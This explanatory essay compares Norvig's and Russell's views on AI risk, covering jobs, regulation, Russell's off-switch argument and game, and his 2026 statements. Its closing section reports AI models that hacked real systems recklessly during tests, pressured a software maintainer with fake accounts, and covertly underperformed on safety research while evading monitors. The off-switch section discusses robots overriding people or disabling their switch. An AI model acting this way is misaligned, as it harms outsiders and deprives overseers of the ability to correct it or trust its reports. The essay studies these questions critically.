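Norvig considers income inequality a problem of all digital technology. A program may be expensive to write, but each extra copy costs almost nothing, so one company can serve everybody and its owners collect most of the money. AI fits this pattern less well, because every chatbot answer uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. But expensive data centres also favour companies that are already rich. He told Digital Disruption that he expects "a few winners take most", with some room for others, because small models have become capable and many customers want to keep their data in-house.

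Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, and their share has fallen gradually since the 1970s. This fits Norvig's claim that automation lets companies capture more of the value, but it is weak evidence about AI, because the decline began decades before ChatGPT and nobody knows what the share would be now without AI. The share also doesn't measure inequality among workers, since it counts both a star engineer's salary and a cleaner's wage as labour income.

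A fall in labour's share also doesn't mean that workers are getting poorer. If an economy grows from $100 to $110 while total pay rises from $50 to $54, labour's share falls from 50% to about 49%, but workers as a group earn 8% more.

Norvig cares more about how fast the job market changes than about how many people end up employed. In 2025 he thought the shocks to the job market still had more to do with the aftermath of Covid, when companies had hired too many people, than with AI. Stanford students who would once have had ten job offers were getting one, and it took longer to arrive. But he did know of a company that no longer employed an artist for logos and slides, which he compared to the disappearance of typists. He expected plenty of jobs to remain.

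He explained the harm of fast change by comparing a full-time job to insurance. People pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, to avoid sudden losses. Similarly, someone who split their time among several companies might be more useful to the world but would never know where their next pay cheque was coming from. If AI makes people change jobs more often, they lose this insurance even if they are rarely unemployed. He thought the economy could grow while "everybody" felt worse.

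A better test of this would track how long jobs last and how much pay people lose when they change jobs. Labour's share of income and the unemployment rate can't test it, because somebody who loses three jobs in two years and quickly finds a new one each time barely affects either figure.

Norvig also gave a reason to think AI adds more here than earlier software did. In the 1980s, he recalled, people predicted that spreadsheets would eliminate 90% of accountants. This didn't happen, because adding up columns was a small part of the work and accountants still had to decide which numbers belonged where. He thinks today's AI may be the first tool that can help with this messier part, which would make the spreadsheet example less reassuring for accountants now.

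### His remedies

Norvig thinks existing law covers most of these harms, since it usually punishes what people do rather than how they do it. Murder, for example, is a crime whatever the weapon. He allows for exceptions, because using a gun can change the nature of a crime. He wants governments involved but worries that they move too slowly, and he told Fiddler that regulators may get some things wrong because they are not technology experts.

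Norvig said the big companies take their internal AI policies seriously, but he wants the policies to be more specific. An engineer told to respect users' data still doesn't know what they may do with a database of faces. He also wants red teams, whose job is to attack a system before criminals do, and outside testing of the kind Underwriters Laboratories does. In 2023 he suggested that certification for software engineers might be optional. By 2025 he thought that perhaps engineers should need it once their models reach a certain level of power, just as people must prove they are qualified before they build a bridge. He also favours a stronger safety net for workers. He mentioned insurance, guilds and a universal basic income, but said he didn't know exactly which was right.

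These proposals suit fraud and job losses better than rare disasters. Prosecution works by deterring people and locking up those it fails to deter, but that is no use after a pathogen has killed a billion people. Company policies are also weakest when they are most expensive to follow, because a firm that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't.

People who worry about extinction could object that a focus on present harms neglects rarer and worse ones. A catastrophe that has not happened can get less money and attention than fraud, even if its expected toll is larger, because fraud produces victims every day who complain to newspapers and vote. Norvig's question of what AI adds to a harm makes this problem worse, because it is easiest to answer when the harm is common enough to count.

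The same measures may serve both purposes. An inspector who can delay the release of a model that writes ransomware could also delay one that helps with pathogens. Better computer security makes break-ins harder for criminals, and would also make them harder for an AI system acting against its owners.

This is a good reply for outside testing, monitored access and security, but a basic income would do little to stop a pandemic. Even the tests overlap only partly. Testers check for misuse by asking the model for something harmful and seeing whether it refuses. A model could pass every such test and still act against its owners' wishes on a harmless task, as some did in 2026, so testers also have to watch how it behaves on harmless requests.

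## How Russell's argument differs

Norvig objects mostly to the idea of a sudden leap in AI ability, but Russell's argument for taking takeover seriously doesn't need one. It starts from the way researchers have designed AI since the field began. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model, in which people set an objective and the machine works out which actions will best achieve it. For example, a route finder minimises travel time, and a chess program maximises its chance of winning.

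### From a fixed objective to lost control

The problem arises when the objective leaves out something people value, which Russell thinks is almost unavoidable outside a laboratory or a board game. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, he pointed out that lists of human values never mention the colour of the sky, because nobody is thinking of changing it. Yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

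Russell argued that a capable machine will typically push the things its objective leaves out to extreme values, because that gains it a little more of what the objective includes. Suppose a machine manages 100 acres, half farmland and half wetland, and its objective counts only crops. Suppose also that the land's value to people is the square root of the farmed acres plus the square root of the wetland acres. The even split has the highest value, about 14.1. A weak machine that can drain only 20 acres of wetland reduces this to 13.8, which people might hardly notice. A more capable machine with the same wrong objective does far more damage, because it can drain all the wetland and reduce the value to 10.

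The harm in this invented example occurs because crops and wetland compete for the same land. A machine has no reason to disturb something that doesn't affect its objective. So the argument is strongest for systems with wide power over land, money or energy, because most things people value depend on those resources.

Pinker objected that no sensible engineer gives a machine a single goal, since a car has brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell replied that a thousand goals still produce one ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will be wrong if anything important is missing. If the designers added wetland to the objective, the machine might use up the groundwater instead. He conceded that adding goals reduces the risk. This matters more than he allowed, because designers can at least remove the failures they foresee.

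The last step in Russell's argument concerns the off switch, and his slogan for it is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If there is a 10% chance that someone will switch a robot off on its way to the coffee machine, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90% to 100%. The same reasoning applies to almost any objective, so staying switched on is an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues because it helps achieve nearly any other goal.

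Pinker answered that his phone does nothing to stop him dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings. The argument doesn't apply to a phone, because a phone makes no plans. The bee fits the argument quite well, because its death serves the colony, which Pinker said bees are programmed to protect. A planning machine would likewise allow itself to be switched off when that served its objective and resist when it didn't.

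None of these steps involves malice or consciousness. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that the danger comes from an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. Such a process could take decades to develop, so the argument doesn't need a hard takeoff either. Russell shares Norvig's view that there will be no single moment when AI overtakes people, because its abilities are uneven.

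The argument fits a chess program better than a chatbot. Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it with feedback, so nobody writes down a full objective for it. Russell told CNN in 2023 that nobody knew whether these models had goals of their own. But he thought they would naturally end up with goals similar to people's, because they learn to imitate people, who write with purposes in mind. The danger would then come from a goal that training had produced by accident, which might be less harmful than a badly written objective but would be harder to inspect.

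### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to build machines that aim to give people what they want but start out uncertain what that is. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Russell and three co-authors, including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, worked out when such a machine would let people switch it off.

In their game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to a person. It can act at once, bypassing her control. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, so she can allow the action or press the off switch. The robot chooses whichever option it expects to be best for her.

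Say the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and she knows whether the action is good, she allows it when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, which is 4 more than acting at once, the next best option.

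Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by waiting for her decision, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. It gains because her choice gives it information. If a well-informed person presses the switch, the action was probably bad, whereas a power cut caused by lightning would not be evidence about the action.

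The gain depends on how confident the robot is and how often the person chooses wrongly:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Person's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 60% | 20% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 60% | 50% | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 2% | 9.8 | 9.7 | −0.1 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

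In this example, the robot should wait for the person only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects its own plan to be wrong. A robot that is 60% confident in its plan should wait for anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but one that is 99% confident should override someone who errs 2% of the time. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect judge, and does worse by waiting for anyone else.

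A machine is sometimes right to override people. The paper's example is a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. But a machine that was wrongly 99% sure of itself would treat a competent adult the same way, and nothing in the game protects her.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and its usefulness. The game also covers only one decision and makes the person the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what the person wanted another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

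The biggest gap is practical, since the game includes no method for training a language model to have the right amount of doubt. Russell told CNN that researchers would have to develop AI all over again on this foundation. He cited estimates that fewer than 100 people were working on it, while tens of billions of dollars went into the old approach.

### The textbook they share

Norvig and Russell agree that much of the difficulty lies in the objective. Russell told Pinker that the first three editions of his and Norvig's textbook used the standard model, for which he bore some responsibility. Norvig told Fiddler that the first edition was mostly about algorithms and that the next two gave more credit to data. He said that by the fourth, they had come to think choosing the objective was "maybe" the hardest part.

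But they have different difficulties in mind. Norvig's example is again software that predicts reoffending, this time to advise on parole. Its designers have records only of arrests and convictions, and both can reflect bias. He added that besides pleasing the judge who uses the software, the designers have to be fair to defendants, victims and their families, and consider what mass imprisonment does to society.

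The problem Norvig describes is that people want conflicting things and can't easily measure them. The parole software does nothing to stop people from changing its objective, and a court that disliked its advice could stop using it. Russell worries about a machine that could prevent its owners from correcting it.

Norvig's example also exposes a weakness in Russell's remedy. The off-switch game has one person with one set of wishes. In a parole case, the judge, the prisoner and the victim may want different things, and a machine that is properly unsure about human wishes still has to decide whose wishes count. Russell acknowledged to CNN that there are eight billion people who all want somewhat different things, but the game doesn't specify how to weigh their wishes against each other.

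Norvig mainly treats AI as a tool that is dangerous when people misuse it, which is why he answered Fiddler's question about controlling AI by discussing malicious uses of technology. Russell treats AI as an agent and locates the danger in its objective. If every user meant well, most of the danger Norvig describes would disappear, but the kind of takeover Russell describes could still happen. Still, Norvig accepts that an AI with the wrong aims will produce the wrong results, and Russell told CNN that he also worried about automated blackmail, disinformation and lost jobs.

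Norvig and Russell do not seem to have debated AI takeover with each other in public, so this comparison rests on separate statements made years apart in answer to different questions. Both signed the 2023 extinction statement, and their private views may be closer than their interviews suggest.

### Russell's replies to sceptics

Several of Russell's replies to other sceptics also apply to Norvig. In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell rejected the idea that people could always switch off a dangerous machine, because a superintelligent system would have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. He compared relying on the switch to trying to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, just by putting stones on the right squares. This is convincing about a machine far more capable than people, but it doesn't show that anyone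 will build one before learning to control it.

Russell also answered the claim that intelligence has too many dimensions for "smarter than humans" to mean anything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, he wrote, but this doesn't help them much, since they survive only because people allow it. The same reply could be made to Norvig's complaint that Good treated intelligence as a "monolithic superpower."

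Some people thought superhuman AI was too distant to worry about. Russell replied that nobody who saw an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start work. The analogy works less well against Norvig, who expects AI to improve gradually, because a series of slightly better models gives people practice that an asteroid doesn't.

The two also differ on how much testing can achieve. Norvig is encouraged by the inspectors who made toasters safe. Russell told Pinker that billions of test calculations had missed an arithmetic fault in Intel's Pentium chip. Testing an AI system would be much harder, because its effects depend on everything it might do in the world.

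Russell's most telling example is an exchange on Facebook with Yann LeCun, then the company's head of AI research. By Russell's account, LeCun said that only someone extremely stupid would put the wrong objective into a powerful system and use it worldwide. Russell asked about maximising clicks. LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago, and when Russell asked why, LeCun said it was the wrong objective. The story shows that clever people do make this mistake, and that they were able to correct it because the algorithm had no way to prevent the change.

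### His position in 2025 and 2026

In 2020 Russell told Pinker that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either find a way to make AI safe or restrict it severely. His forecast may have been close to Norvig's.

Russell has since sounded much more worried, partly because he thinks competition will stop companies from acting on the warnings. In February 2026 he spoke of "AI systems themselves taking control", with civilisation as collateral damage, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell believed the heads of the main AI companies all wanted to disarm, but that investors would remove anyone who did so alone.

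Russell also sets a very strict limit on acceptable risk. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his December 2025 testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. He said people would accept a risk of extinction closer to one in 100 million a year, and that nothing he had heard from experts or company heads suggested the risk from AI was anywhere near that low. Over a century, his limit is about one in a million. A 1% risk from AI over the same period would be 10,000 times higher. So Russell and an optimist could make the same forecast and still disagree about whether to go ahead with AI development.

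This standard explains why Russell objects to the plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development without stopping it. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), Russell wanted governments to certify models before release, as they do aircraft, however long that took. Norvig likes certificates too, but his favourite example is a voluntary sticker that helps shoppers choose, not a mandatory certificate like the one a plane needs before an airline can carry passengers in it.

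However, it isn't clear how an AI system would earn Russell's certificate. He admitted in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that "safe" is hard to define for AI, but fairly easy to define for a plane. He also doubts that testing can give much confidence, so his rule might effectively ban more capable models until somebody finds a way to prove them safe.

InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Russell called perfect alignment, in which machines know exactly what people want, unattainable. He regretted having popularised the idea by using the term in 2014. His view is consistent with the off-switch game, where the robot is safer because it knows that it doesn't know exactly what people want. He was commenting on OpenAI's decision to scrap a model that had behaved deceptively in tests. "I think it's about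 time", he said of the decision in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The decision was the kind of response to a warning that he had hoped for in 2020.

### Models that misbehaved in 2026

Three reports from 2026 help test whether the danger lies mainly in the user. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

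No user had bad aims in these cases, and they fit Russell's account of a goal that leaves something out, since the models gave too little weight to the owners of the systems they attacked. Someone who sees AI as a tool could reply that people set the task and made the mistake, like a person who fires a gun without checking what is behind the target. But unlike a gun, a model can ignore evidence that somebody is standing there. The cases are weak evidence about takeover because the models were carrying out a test and did not try to hide what they did.

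Britain's AI Security Institute investigated whether a mistaken belief could explain such behaviour. In one of the institute's tests, a Claude model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, describes how the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the attack rate, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

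Russell had anticipated something like this in his 2019 reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks thought a program clever enough to subvert society to achieve its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell answered that it might well understand them, but they would be "none of its concern".

The result has other possible explanations. The model may not have believed what the institute told it, and the institute had turned off safeguards that would normally limit hacking. Newer Claude models attacked less, the kind of gradual correction Norvig expects. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from that suspicion. Deceiving a stranger during a test doesn't show that a model wants lasting control, though such deception would be useful in a takeover.

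The third case doesn't fit either man's account well. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on similar tasks framed as making AI more capable. The model did not disclose this, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI said the model would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

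The gap grew during training, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. It was not misuse, and there is no sign that anyone had written down the wrong objective. The case is closer to what Russell described to CNN, where a model picks up goals that nobody chose for it.

Secretly doing poor work is far less extreme than seizing power, but it could make a later takeover harder to prevent. In the off-switch game, waiting for a person's decision is valuable only because she can judge the robot's plan. A system that misleads her about its work makes her more likely to judge wrongly, and it could mislead the independent inspectors Norvig hopes for in the same way.
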